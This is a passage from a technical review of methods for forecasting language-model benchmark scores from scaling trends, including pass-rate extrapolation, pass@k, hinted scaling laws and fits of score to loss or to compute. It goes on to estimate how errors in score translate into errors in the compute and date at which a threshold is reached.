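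Researchers trained two series of models, one on code and one on a mixture of code and other text. They fitted curves to the pass rates of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, then forecast the pass rate of the largest model, which had 2.4 billion. One method averaged the pass rates over all questions before fitting a curve, and the other fitted a separate curve to each question and averaged the forecasts.

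| Benchmark and training data | Measured pass rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 0.05990 | 0.06550 (9% too high) | 0.05987 (0.05% too low) |
| HumanEval, mixture | 0.04279 | 0.05191 (21% too high) | 0.04402 (3% too high) |
| Date Understanding, mixture | 0.00346 | 0.00377 (9% too high) | 0.00352 (2% too high) |
| Emoji Movie, mixture | 0.00261 | 0.00238 (9% too low) | 0.00311 (19% too high) |

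The measurements rest on one or two successes per problem, so they are much too imprecise to justify a match as close as 0.05987 against 0.05990. That match is also the best of four results. On Emoji Movie, fitting each question separately made the forecast worse.

Still, separate curves helped in three of the four cases, as one would expect when questions vary in difficulty. A single curve fitted to the average misses the slowdown that comes once models have nearly solved the easy questions, so its predictions are too high, as they were in those three cases.

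The small models rarely or never solved the hardest questions, which left too few points to fit a curve. For these questions, Hu and colleagues forecast the loss on the correct answer and converted it to a pass rate, using the relation between the two on easier questions. The most accurate forecasts therefore used both loss and sampling.

The extrapolation was short. The largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and, because the training data grew in proportion, used about 2.6 times the compute. These tests therefore provide little evidence about forecasts of scores that only much larger models would reach.

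PassUntil requires the weakest assumption about the single-attempt score, because it measures that score directly. It only assumes that the trend at pass rates of one in 100,000 continues at useful pass rates. The same researchers' results on accelerated emergence, in the previous section, show that the trend sometimes doesn't continue.

### Training the small models on the task

A smoother measure does not always solve the problem for multiple-choice tests. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that scores on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, stayed flat and then rose even when they measured the probability of the correct answer. They therefore finetuned the models, which means training them further on examples of one task. With finetuning, scores start to rise in weaker models, and the more examples used,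 the weaker the models in which the rise begins.

The researchers used pretraining loss as the measure of a model's strength, because models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well. They described the score as flat until the loss $\ell$ falls below a critical value $\ell^*$, and then as a straight line:

$$\text{score} = b + a\,\max(\ell^* - \ell,\ 0)$$

The critical loss depends on the number of finetuning examples, $D$:

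$$\ell^*(D) = c + m\,(\log D)^{\gamma}$$

A forecaster finetunes small models on different amounts of data, fits all the constants together, and then lowers $D$, the amount of finetuning data, to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting $\ell^*$ is the loss at which a model should start to score above chance without finetuning. A scaling law for loss converts $\ell^*$ into compute or parameters.

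Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, an open family of language models. They fitted their predictions to saved versions of the 3-billion-parameter model, which still scored at or near chance when prompted, and checked the results using the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The predicted critical loss was off by 0.022 nats on GSM8K, 0.041 on MMLU, 0.003 on CommonsenseQA and 0.064 on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical.

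They counted an error of up to 0.1 nats as a success, which is a generous limit. In the Llama 2 figures from elsewhere in the study, a drop of 0.1 nats separates the 13-billion- and 34-billion-parameter models, which were trained on the same amount of text. If OpenLLaMA behaves similarly, a forecast could be off by a factor of about 2.6 in parameters and still be counted as a success.

To test how far ahead the method could forecast, the researchers removed the strongest of the 3-billion-parameter versions from the fit, one at a time. The forecasts succeeded with up to 4.3 times less compute than the first model to score above chance on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. With less compute than that, the forecasts could fail badly. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out just the last saved version increased the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats.

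Snell and colleagues also made one forecast they could not check, because it was for models that did not exist. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems on its first attempt. After finetuning Llama 2 models of three sizes, they estimated that if Meta trained a larger model on the same data, scores would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters. The 90% interval was roughly 250 to 500 billion with one statistical method and 225 to 830 billion with another.

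The method assumes that a model shown a few examples in its prompt behaves like one finetuned on the same number of examples. This may be wrong, because prompting and finetuning seem to work differently. Changing the number of examples in the prompt hardly shifted the critical loss on MMLU, while even a very restricted form of finetuning shifted it about as much as full finetuning. Snell and colleagues don't know whether finetuning speeds up the learning of an ability or reveals one that the model already has.

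Their forecast is also narrower than the crossing formula, because it predicts only where the score rises above chance. They designed the straight line above that point to locate the bend, not to predict higher scores, so a developer who wants to know when a model will reach 80% still needs another curve. Once the score is clearly above chance, the developer can fit that curve to the score itself.

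### Counting several attempts as one

Another way to raise a low score is to let the model try many times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a single question with pass rate $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$, so a model that succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts has a pass@10,000 of 63%.

This changes both the crossing scale and the apparent exponent, even if the model stays the same. The table assumes that all questions are equally hard and that −log(pass rate) for one attempt falls with an exponent of exactly 0.3.

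| Attempts, k | Single-attempt pass rate needed for a pass@k of 50% | Scale at which pass@k reaches 50%, compared with one attempt | Apparent exponent where one attempt in 100,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | the same | 0.30 |
| 10 | 6.7% | 1/93 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.69% | 1/710 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.0069% | 1/6,300 | 1.40 |

The exponent rises because, at low pass rates, pass@k is roughly $k$ times the pass rate, so its negative logarithm is smaller by about $\log k$. Subtracting a constant from a falling curve makes each drop a larger fraction of what remains, which looks like a steeper power law. The subtraction also means that pass@k cannot follow an exact power law of this form if the single-attempt score does.

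Three of the researchers behind the 2023 paper on emergence as a mirage measured the effect with a colleague. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested saved versions of Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. They planned to draw at least 16,384 answers to each problem from each version. For every $k$, they then fitted

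$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) = E(k) + A(k)\,C^{-\alpha(k)}$$

On GSM8K, the exponent for compute rose from 0.121 to 0.375 as the number of attempts increased from 1 to 10,000, and the floor fell from about 2 to zero by about 100 attempts. On MATH, the exponent reached about 0.58, but a floor of 0.45 remained at 10,000 attempts.

The floors strongly affect the crossing scale. A floor of 2 limits the score to about 14%, so the GSM8K curve for a single attempt never reaches 50% at any amount of compute. The curve for 10,000 attempts rises from 10% to 50% with about 25 times the compute. The single-attempt curve needs roughly 50 million times the compute to rise from 1% to 10%, or about 7 million times if the floor is 1.9 instead of 2. Many later models have scored well above 14% on GSM8K with one attempt, although they were trained differently. The single-attempt floor probably results from fitting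 low scores, which cannot show where a curve levels off, rather than from a real limit.

Schaeffer and colleagues then held out the model with the most compute and tried to forecast its results from models with less. For 1 and 100 attempts, the forecasts became reliable once the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the held-out model's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include models within about one and a half orders of magnitude. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unstable.

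Even the reliable forecasts had an error of about 10% in −log(pass@k). If the true score were 2%, a forecast with that error would be 1.4% or 3.0%. Fitting parameters and tokens separately described the tested models more closely but did not improve the forecast for the largest one by much.

More sampling would help, but it is expensive. A problem with a pass rate below one in 16,384 will probably look unsolvable after 16,384 attempts. The study drew about 500 million answers for GSM8K alone and estimated their cost at more than $112,000. However, the calculation uses 320,000 answers per problem, while the accompanying text gives 32,000. Correcting this lowers the estimate to about $11,000. The cost is inversely proportional to the lowest pass rate one wants to detect.

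A forecast of pass@100 is useful when a program can check the answers, because someone can then generate a hundred and keep a correct one. It doesn't give the single-attempt score unless the forecaster also knows how pass rates vary between questions. A pass@100 of 50% might mean a model solves half the questions every time and the rest never, which gives a single-attempt score of 50%. If all questions are equally hard, the same pass@100 means a single-attempt score of 0.69%.

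### Giving the model part of the solution

The newest approach makes the questions easier by a controlled amount and uses the easier versions to forecast the original score. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, call the amount of help the hint level, $H$, where zero means no help. They tried three kinds of hint:

- Truncation shows the model the first part of a worked solution, and $H$ is the fraction shown.
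- Masking shows the whole solution with some words hidden, and $H$ is the fraction left visible.
- Logit mixing uses a stronger model as a teacher. At each token, it adds the teacher's scores for the possible next tokens, multiplied by $H$, to those of the model being tested.

The worked solutions leave out the final answer, so the model can't copy it. With half the words of each solution visible, almost all the models in one family scored above 7% on GSM8K, although most scored close to zero without help.

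For each kind of hint, the researchers fitted one surface to all the models and hint levels:

$$\text{score} = \max\left(F,\ B + (U-B)\,\sigma(\beta_1 \log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic S-curve, $B$ and $U$ are its lower and upper limits, and $F$ is the lowest score the formula allows. Scale $C$ is training compute or, for some families, parameter count. To forecast a larger model's unassisted score, one sets $C$ to that model's scale and $H$ to zero.

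The important assumption is that hints can substitute for compute at a fixed rate. If $\beta_1$ is 2 and $\beta_2$ is 10, for instance, a model trained with $10^{20}$ operations and given a hint level of 0.3 would score as well as a model trained with $10^{21.5}$ operations and given no hint. The hint moves the S-curve along the logarithmic axis without changing its shape, and requiring more correct parts does the same in the opposite direction. Small models with hints can therefore show what the upper part of the curve looks like.

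The test that extrapolated furthest used Delphi, a family of models trained at 12 levels of compute from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ operations. Without hints, every model below $10^{22}$ operations scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K, and the largest scored 25.9%. van Adrichem and colleagues used logit mixing, and the teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was given the worked solution. Using only models trained with up to $10^{20}$ operations, they forecast the score of the largest model, which used a thousand times more compute, to within 3 percentage points.

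An ordinary S-curve fitted to the unassisted scores of the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Adding models with up to $10^{22}$ operations reduced the error only to 12 points, since nearly all the added scores were also close to zero. When the researchers fitted the curve to only the three smallest levels of compute, the forecast was too high. As in the MATH forecast, scores this low barely constrain the curve.

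The hinted forecast was more stable. Over nine choices of which models to include in the fit, its average error was 3.3 points and its largest was 6.6. But this depended on repeated training runs. The main results averaged three runs at every level of compute except the highest, and with only one run at each level, the average error rose to 10.2 points. Only one model was trained with $10^{23}$ operations, so nobody knows how far from 25.9% a second one would have scored.

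Truncation and masking need no teacher, but neither worked well alone beyond a tenfold increase in compute. Masking gave forecasts that were much too low, and truncation gave forecasts that were much too high. The researchers averaged the two, which works as long as the errors happen to cancel. One reason for the errors is that weak models can't make much use of a written hint. Delphi models below $10^{22}$ operations scored at most 12% even when truncation showed them the whole solution up to the answer.

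The average of the two hinted forecasts did well in other model families, over shorter ranges. Across the Delphi, Qwen and Gemma models and three benchmarks, hinted forecasts had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary curve. In one case, the ordinary curve predicted a score near 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the average was off by 3 points. These families are a weaker test because their developers did not train them as a controlled series.

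Logit mixing can also break the assumption that larger models do better at every hint level. On AIME, a mathematics competition, small Qwen2.5 models scored higher than large ones at intermediate levels. The small models spread probability more evenly across the possible next tokens, so the same addition from the teacher changed their output more. Rescaling the teacher's scores mostly removed the problem and reduced the forecast error for the largest model from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but the researchers chose this correction after seeing the results.

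They also tested extra attempts as a kind of hint, fitting the same surface to pass@k and setting $k$ to 1 for the forecast. This forecast was usually better than the one from the ordinary curve but worse than the one from showing partial solutions.

Some ways of raising the scores don't improve the forecasts. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues replaced the model's answer with the correct one in a random fraction $H$ of cases. The score is then $H + (1-H)$ times the unassisted score, so all models that score zero without help get the same score as each other at any given hint level. The forecasts were very poor, and the researchers proved that they had to be, because a hinted score that depends only on $H$ and the unassisted score adds no information beyond the unassisted score. A useful hint has to help a stronger model more than a weaker one while both still score zero without it.

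All these tests used existing models, and no GSM8K score without hints exceeded 25.9%. The increase in scale that matches a given amount of help could be different closer to a threshold of 80%. The method also needs a benchmark with verified solutions whose reasoning a model can follow. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the researchers had to get these solutions from models much stronger than the ones they were testing. A developer forecasting the first model able to solve a problem would have no such solution to reveal.

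## 2024 to 2026: forecasting a score from loss or straight from compute

A developer whose models already score well above chance can see a trend without hints or thousands of samples per question, and can extend it to a larger model in two ways. A two-step fit predicts the larger model's loss and then converts that loss into a score. A direct fit predicts the score from training compute. Studies of both methods mostly report errors of a few percentage points, which can put the estimate of the compute needed to reach a threshold off by a factor of two or more.

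### The two-step fit

For the first step, the forecaster trains a series of small models, measures each one's loss on the right answers to the benchmark questions, and fits a power law to these losses. For the second, the forecaster plots the models' scores against their losses and fits an S-curve such as

$$\text{accuracy} = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{k(L - L_0)}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $b$ is the score expected from guessing and $a+b$ is the ceiling. $L_0$ is the loss at which the score is halfway between $b$ and $a+b$, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is.

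Several groups published versions of this method in 2024. According to Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Meta used it for its Llama 3 models, relating training compute to a normalized loss on the right option and then using an S-curve to forecast multiple-choice scores. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues applied the same two steps to a "ladder" of small models. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues started from the loss on general text instead. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give their second step as an exponential, which for accuracy can be written

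$$\text{score} = b + a\,e^{-cL}$$

This curve starts from the chance level $b$ at high loss and has no separate maximum score, so the highest score it can predict is the one at the lowest possible loss.

Since models with the same loss tend to score alike, one S-curve can cover models with different numbers of parameters and tokens.

To forecast a threshold $\tau$, one works backward. The S-curve gives the loss at which accuracy reaches $\tau$:

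$$L^* = L_0 + \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{a+b-\tau}{\tau-b}$$

The power law then gives the scale at which a model reaches $L^*$. Suppose guessing gives 25%, the ceiling is 100%, $k$ is 6 and $L_0$ is 0.9. Suppose also that the largest model so far has a loss of 1.1, which corresponds to a score of 42%, and that the loss falls with an exponent of 0.1 and no floor. A score of 80% requires a loss of 0.73, which takes 59 times that model's scale.

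Small changes to the S-curve's constants greatly change the predicted scale. If $L_0$ is 0.85 instead of 0.9, the curve's score for the largest model falls from 42% to 39%, but the scale needed to reach the target score rises from 59 to 120 times that model's scale. If the ceiling is 90% and the other constants stay the same, the curve's score for the largest model is 40%, and the scale needed is about 330 times that model's. Chance alone can produce these two- or three-point differences in score on a test with a few hundred questions.

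### Wrong options also matter

The loss in a two-step fit measures only the probability the model gives the right option. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that accuracy on a multiple-choice test also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which that loss does not determine.

For example, a small model might give the right option a probability of 5% and the most probable wrong option 4%. (The options need not add up to 100%, because the model also gives some probability to other text.) A larger model might give them 10% and 12%. Its loss on the right option is lower, at 2.3 instead of 3.0, but it gets the question wrong and the small model gets it right.

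Even when only the probability on the answer options is counted, the right option's share does not determine whether the model answers correctly. A right option with 40% is the top choice if the other three have 20% each, but one with 45% is not if a wrong option has 50%. A full forecast would also have to predict the wrong options' probabilities for each question, because an average across questions does not show which option is most likely on any one of them.

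A two-step fit can still work if the probability of wrong options changes in the same way throughout a series of models, because the S-curve then accounts for the change. This seems to happen when one team trains all the models the same way. Krajewski and colleagues fitted S-curves from various measures of loss to scores in their own series. Most of the curves, including the one for loss on general web text, explained more than 95% of the variance.

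Loss does not reliably predict benchmark scores across model families. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 models from six families by their loss on web text and compared that ranking with their ranking on six difficult reasoning benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A weighted loss on worked solutions to the benchmark questions did no better, at 0.33. An S-curve fitted to one developer's models may therefore give the wrong score for another developer's model, even with an exact forecast of that model's loss.

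### The direct fit

Krajewski and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained a large grid of models, the largest with 17 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Their direct fit is

$$-\log(Q) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $Q$ is the score and $C$ is training compute. OpenAI used almost the same curve for GPT-4, but Krajewski and colleagues average the scores before taking the logarithm, so they forecast the benchmark score itself.

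On multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled the score so that guessing gives zero, as Finnveden had done:

$$Q' = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{random}}}{1 - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

For most of the multiple-choice tests, they measured the chance level instead of assuming it, by averaging the scores of ten tiny models. It was 53% on PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge and has two options per question. ARC consists of school science questions, mostly with four options, and its chance level was 29% on the easy set and 21.5% on the hard set.

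They fitted the curve to models trained with $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations, leaving out any that scored less than five points above chance, and forecast the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, another science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K. The "broken" power law of Caballero and colleagues, with one change of slope, had an average error of 2.5 points. Each form was better on six of the 12 benchmarks, so the extra constants did not clearly improve forecasts this far beyond the fitted models.

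The fits all used models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. To cover other ratios, the researchers gave parameters and tokens separate terms in the formula, as Hoffmann and colleagues did for loss. The new formula's predictions for held-out models, which included every model trained on 160 tokens per parameter, were off by an average of 1.8 points.

### Comparing the two methods

Krajewski and colleagues also built two-step forecasts from their own models. The direct fit had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.7 for a two-step fit with an S-curve and 4.4 for one with a straight line. They attribute the difference to compounding errors, because an error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score. The two-step forecasts also needed training runs with more compute before they became reliable.

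This is decent evidence for the direct fit, but the comparison probably leaves out mathematics, programming and written answers. The paper describes the averages as covering all benchmarks, but the direct fit's errors average 1.5 points only when the average is limited to five multiple-choice tests: SciQ, PIQA, the two halves of ARC, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a description. The same five tests also reproduce the broken power law's average. The comparison also comes from the team that proposed the direct fit, and Meta or Bhagia and colleagues might have tuned the two-step version differently.

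According to the paper, two-step fits often matched the training data better but still forecast worse. On average, however, the direct fit matched the training data better, explaining 98.6% of the variance in the fitted models' scores, compared with 97.4% for the two-step S-curve.

### Fitting a ceiling

The basic direct fit has no ceiling below a perfect score. Krajewski and colleagues also tried a version with a constant $E$ added to the right-hand side, which caps the score at $e^{-E}$.

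On PIQA, the fitted limit was 0.90, and the forecast error fell from 1.5 points to 0.2. On HellaSwag, the limit was 0.91, and the error fell from 3.0 points to 0.8. For seven of the 12 benchmarks, the fitted limit was 1, so the curve was the same as the original.

On WebQuestions, a benchmark of factual questions with written answers, the fitted limit was 0.51. Krajewski and colleagues consider this unlikely to be correct, because all the scores in the fit were far below it. Even so, including the limit reduced the forecast error from 1.7 points to 0.3 in a short test.

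The two versions give different forecasts for a distant threshold. With the ceiling, predicted accuracy on WebQuestions never reaches 60%, while without it the published curve reaches 60% at about $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, over a thousand times the compute of the largest training run in the study.

### From an error in score to an error in scale

Papers report how far a forecast score was from the measured one. Someone forecasting a threshold needs to know how far the crossing scale could be off, and that also depends on how fast the score is rising:

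$$\text{factor in scale} \approx 10^{\,\text{error in points} \,/\, \text{points gained per tenfold increase}}$$

If scores rise by 15 points per tenfold increase in scale, a 6-point error in the forecast score puts the predicted scale off by a factor of $10^{0.4}$, or about 2.5. If they rise by only 2 points, the same error puts it off by a factor of 1,000.

The table applies this to the direct forecasts of Krajewski and colleagues. The slopes come from their fitted curves at roughly the scores the held-out models reached. (The printed coefficients seem to have the wrong headings, since they would give exponents between 7 and 19. Reading the first column as $e^{-\alpha}$ and the second as $\ln A$ reproduces the measured scores and gives exponents between 0.13 and 0.37.)

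| Benchmark | Typical held-out score | Average error, points | Points gained per tenfold compute | Error as a factor in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 93% | 0.5 | 4 | 1.3 |
| PIQA | 81% | 1.5 | 5 | 2.0 |
| HellaSwag | 80% | 3.0 | 11 | 1.8 |
| ARC, easy half | 78% | 1.9 | 8 | 1.8 |
| GSM8K | 58% | 5.6 | 27 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | 33% | 1.7 | 15 | 1.3 |

The GSM8K forecast has by far the largest error in score, but the PIQA forecast has a larger error in the compute needed to reach a given score. GSM8K scores were rising so fast with compute that an error of 5.6 points corresponds to a factor of only 1.6 in compute, while an error of 1.5 points on PIQA corresponds to a factor of 2. Both factors are large given that the largest held-out model had only 6.7 times the compute of the largest fitted one.

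On the five tests in the two-step comparison, scores rose by an average of about 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the direct fit's error of 1.5 points corresponds to a factor of 1.5 in compute, and the two-step fit's error of 4.7 points corresponds to a factor of almost 4.

The conversion also shows that a steep S-curve is less of a problem for threshold forecasts than for score forecasts. If the predicted loss is off by 0.05, a steeper S-curve makes the error in score larger, but it also makes the score rise faster with scale. These effects cancel in the forecast of the crossing scale, which is off by the extra scale needed to lower the loss by 0.05.

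### A forecast for BIG-Bench Hard

The best-known forecast from this line of work is in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The paper uses scores from 36 model sizes in 11 architectures, covering five orders of magnitude in compute. It fits S-curves to the average scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks.

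The models had trained on very different amounts of text for their size, so compute alone was a poor measure of scale. Epoch AI put each model's parameters and tokens into a scaling law for loss and calculated the least compute that could give the same loss, which it called scaled compute. The method uses a loss calculated from scale rather than a measured one, so better data or a better training method does not change a model's scaled compute.

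To test the method, the institute left out the largest models and forecast their scores. The average error was 6 points for forecasts one order of magnitude ahead. Forecasts based only on low-scoring models could not extend far ahead. Single BIG-Bench tasks were harder to predict than the averages. More than half of the tasks had errors below 10%, but some, especially multiple-choice tasks, had much larger errors.

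Epoch AI then forecast that models would pass 80%, which it took as human level, at around $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations of scaled compute. It gave them about a 90% chance of doing so by $5 \times 10^{26}$, eight times as much.

Models crossed the threshold earlier. In its December 2023 Gemini report, Google listed BIG-Bench Hard scores of 83.1% for GPT-4 and 83.6% for Gemini Ultra. GPT-4 used an estimated $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, a third of the forecast amount. Its scaled compute cannot exceed the compute it used, because scaled compute is the minimum needed to reach a given loss.

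If the curve rose by 15 points per tenfold increase near the threshold, it would have put GPT-4 at about 73%, which is 10 points too low. That error is somewhat worse than the average in the institute's tests. Some of the gap may come from better data, training after the main run or different prompts, which the curve doesn't cover. GPT-4 had also been on sale for three months when Epoch AI published the forecast, so the best models had probably already passed the threshold.

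### How often there is a curve to fit

To find out how often scores follow a simple curve, Lourie and colleagues plotted score against loss for each of the 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data. On 18 of the tasks, or 39%, the score improved smoothly and closely fitted the expected form. On the other 28, the score changed direction, jumped, scattered widely, showed no trend or fell as loss improved.

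Patel and colleagues cite this result as evidence that most such fits fail to extrapolate. However, the 39% measures how often the curve has the right shape, not how often a forecast for a hidden model comes close. Some of the 28 tasks may also be predictable with a different curve. Lourie and colleagues counted S-shaped improvement as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, but the S-curve in a two-step fit is meant for this shape.

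Their other finding is more troubling for forecasters. Apparently harmless choices changed the trend:

- On HellaSwag, models trained on two different collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better at the same loss.
- On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, switching the text used to measure loss reversed which training collection looked better.
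- On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study's data but followed a clean curve in another's. The first study had given the models fewer answer options.
- On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one study's scores showed no trend, because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. A trend appeared in the study with the wider range.

The last case reflects a shortage of data, not a failure of the method. The others mean that a fitted curve applies only to the combination of training data, test format and loss measure it was fitted on. Lourie and colleagues found different trends on three of the ten tasks the two studies shared, so a forecaster cannot safely reuse a curve from someone else's experiments.

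Krajewski and colleagues present their results as a challenge to claims that benchmark scores are unpredictable, but their study and Lourie and colleagues' mostly test different conditions. Krajewski and colleagues used one training method, added mathematics and code to the training data to raise scores on those subjects, chose 12 popular benchmarks, and excluded models that scored close to chance. Their results show how accurate a forecast can be once a benchmark has started to respond to scale. Lourie and colleagues included every task in an existing collection, even those on which scores had barely changed, and found that many tasks do not respond to scale in an orderly way.

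They agree that training data matters. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, curves still fit the scores on eight benchmarks well, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. A curve fitted to the original data mixture would have wrongly predicted that these models would reach the target score on code and mathematics. The researchers say forecasts are reliable only for a fixed data mixture and above an amount of compute that differs between tasks.

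The studies disagree on whether loss is a useful intermediate step. Lourie and colleagues describe earlier attempts to predict scores directly from parameters, data or compute as noisy, and note that many researchers found loss more stable. In the Apple experiments, compute predicted scores better than loss did. Both findings can be right, because compute is a clean measure of scale within one carefully planned series of models, while loss helps to compare models whose sizes and training data vary.

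### Measuring agreement with a worked solution

Patel and colleagues looked for a predictor more closely related to the task than loss or compute. They gave a model worked solutions by stronger models and recorded, at each token, how well its predictions agreed with the solution. One measure is how often the next token is among the model's top five choices, and another is how uncertain the model is. Ten such measures, each averaged with eight different weightings, gave 80 "proxy metrics". Because the model reads solutions instead of writing its own, these measures can improve while its scores are still close to zero.

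The researchers forecast accuracy using saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They fitted curves to versions from the first 80,000 training steps and predicted the scores after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The average error over ten multiple-choice benchmarks was 2.4 points with proxy metrics, 5.9 with loss on web text and 5.5 with compute.

The proxy forecast's record is more mixed than its average suggests, as it was the most accurate of the three on only five of the ten benchmarks. On HellaSwag, its error was 0.3 points, compared with about 10 for the others. On OpenBookQA, a science test, it was off by 6.9 points while the compute forecast was almost exact, and on the easy half of ARC it was off by 4.9 points while the loss forecast was off by 0.1. The paper describes the proxy forecast as comparable even where another method wins, but that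 is hard to defend for OpenBookQA and the easy half of ARC.

All ten errors also come from a single training run, and scale here means the amount of training data that one model had seen. Patel and colleagues say they do not know whether the curves hold across model sizes. A developer could use the method to decide whether to continue a run, but it has not yet produced an estimate of how many parameters a model needs to reach a given score.

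For difficult reasoning benchmarks, where an early signal would be most valuable, the researchers extrapolated the proxy metrics but not the scores. Anyone using such a forecast would still have to convert the proxy metric into accuracy, which brings back the second step of the two-step fit.

### The best score for a compute budget

Most of the fits above follow average or typical scores. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead estimated the best score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, using the best current practice for the rest of training. They gathered results for about 7,000 model versions released between 2022 and 2026 and fitted an S-curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute. At $10^{24}$ operations, the fitted scores are 70% on BIG-Bench Hard, 54% on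 the hardest MATH problems and 42% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

Solving such a curve for a threshold gives the compute at which an excellent training method would reach it. Most developers would need more.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, usually three months later. If the curve is still right, 98% of the newer models should score below it. On four of the six benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard, the actual share was within two percentage points of 98%.

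This check can show that a curve has become too low, but it can hardly show that one is too high. Even if a curve were far too high, 100% of models would score below it, which is still within two percentage points of 98%. The researchers' other error measure also penalizes a curve that is too high only about a fiftieth as much as one that is too low. They compared models only within the compute range that both periods covered, so the check does not test the curve at larger compute budgets.

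The curve did move on mathematics. In a separate fit based on model size and release date, the estimated best attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the estimate for the same size rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept their advantage. A forecast of the model size needed to score 80% on the hardest MATH problems would therefore have gone out of date, even if it had been right when it was made.

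### When a new design changes the exponent

The Baidu group concluded in 2017 that a better network design lowers the whole curve but leaves its slope unchanged. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, report exceptions. Their most successful design deepens the network during training by adding blocks of layers. The researchers tuned each design separately at several amounts of compute and fitted loss curves that include a floor.

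At $10^{20}$ operations, a standard network needed 1.55 times the compute of the growing one to reach the same loss. At $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ it needed 1.8 times, and the fitted curves imply 2.7 times at $10^{25}$. A developer who extrapolated from standard networks and then switched to this design would overestimate the compute needed by that factor. If a benchmark score rises 15 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a 6-point error in the predicted score leads to a compute error of about the same size.

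The researchers tested the fit by training a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times as much compute as any model in the fit, and its loss matched the prediction. This supports the first step of a two-step forecast for the new design, predicting loss from compute. The model also matched the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on CORE, an average over many language benchmarks, with about a twentieth of the compute.

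The new design accounts for only a small part of that saving. If equal loss means an equal CORE score, a standard network trained with the same care would have needed 1.8 times the compute of the growing network, so the remaining factor of about 11 comes from other improvements since 2020, such as better data and training methods. A direct fit to the GPT-3 models would not have predicted any of this saving.

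## 2023 to 2026: from scale to date, and the success rate required of agents

To turn a crossing scale into a date, a forecaster has to assume how fast developers will increase scale. If it grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the wait is

$$\text{years} = \frac{\log(s^*/s_0)}{\log g}$$

With an exponent of 0.3, a model needs 214 times as much scale to get all five parts of an answer right half the time as it needs to get a single part right half the time. If scale means training compute and developers increase it fivefold each year, reaching that scale takes another 3.3 years.

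Predicted dates are less sensitive to the exponent than predicted amounts of compute. With an exponent of 0.25, the multiple almost triples, to 625, but the wait only grows to four years. This advantage matters less when exponents are small. A task with ten parts, at an exponent of 0.1, needs 10 billion times the scale. Reaching that would take 14 years of fivefold annual growth, which few people would assume developers can sustain.

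Better algorithms shorten the wait by reducing the compute a given score requires. If that requirement falls by a factor of $a$ each year, the denominator becomes $\log g + \log a$. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that $a$ is about 6, which would cut the wait from 3.3 years to 1.6. But its estimates range from 1, which would leave the wait at 3.3 years, to 50, which would cut it to about one year.

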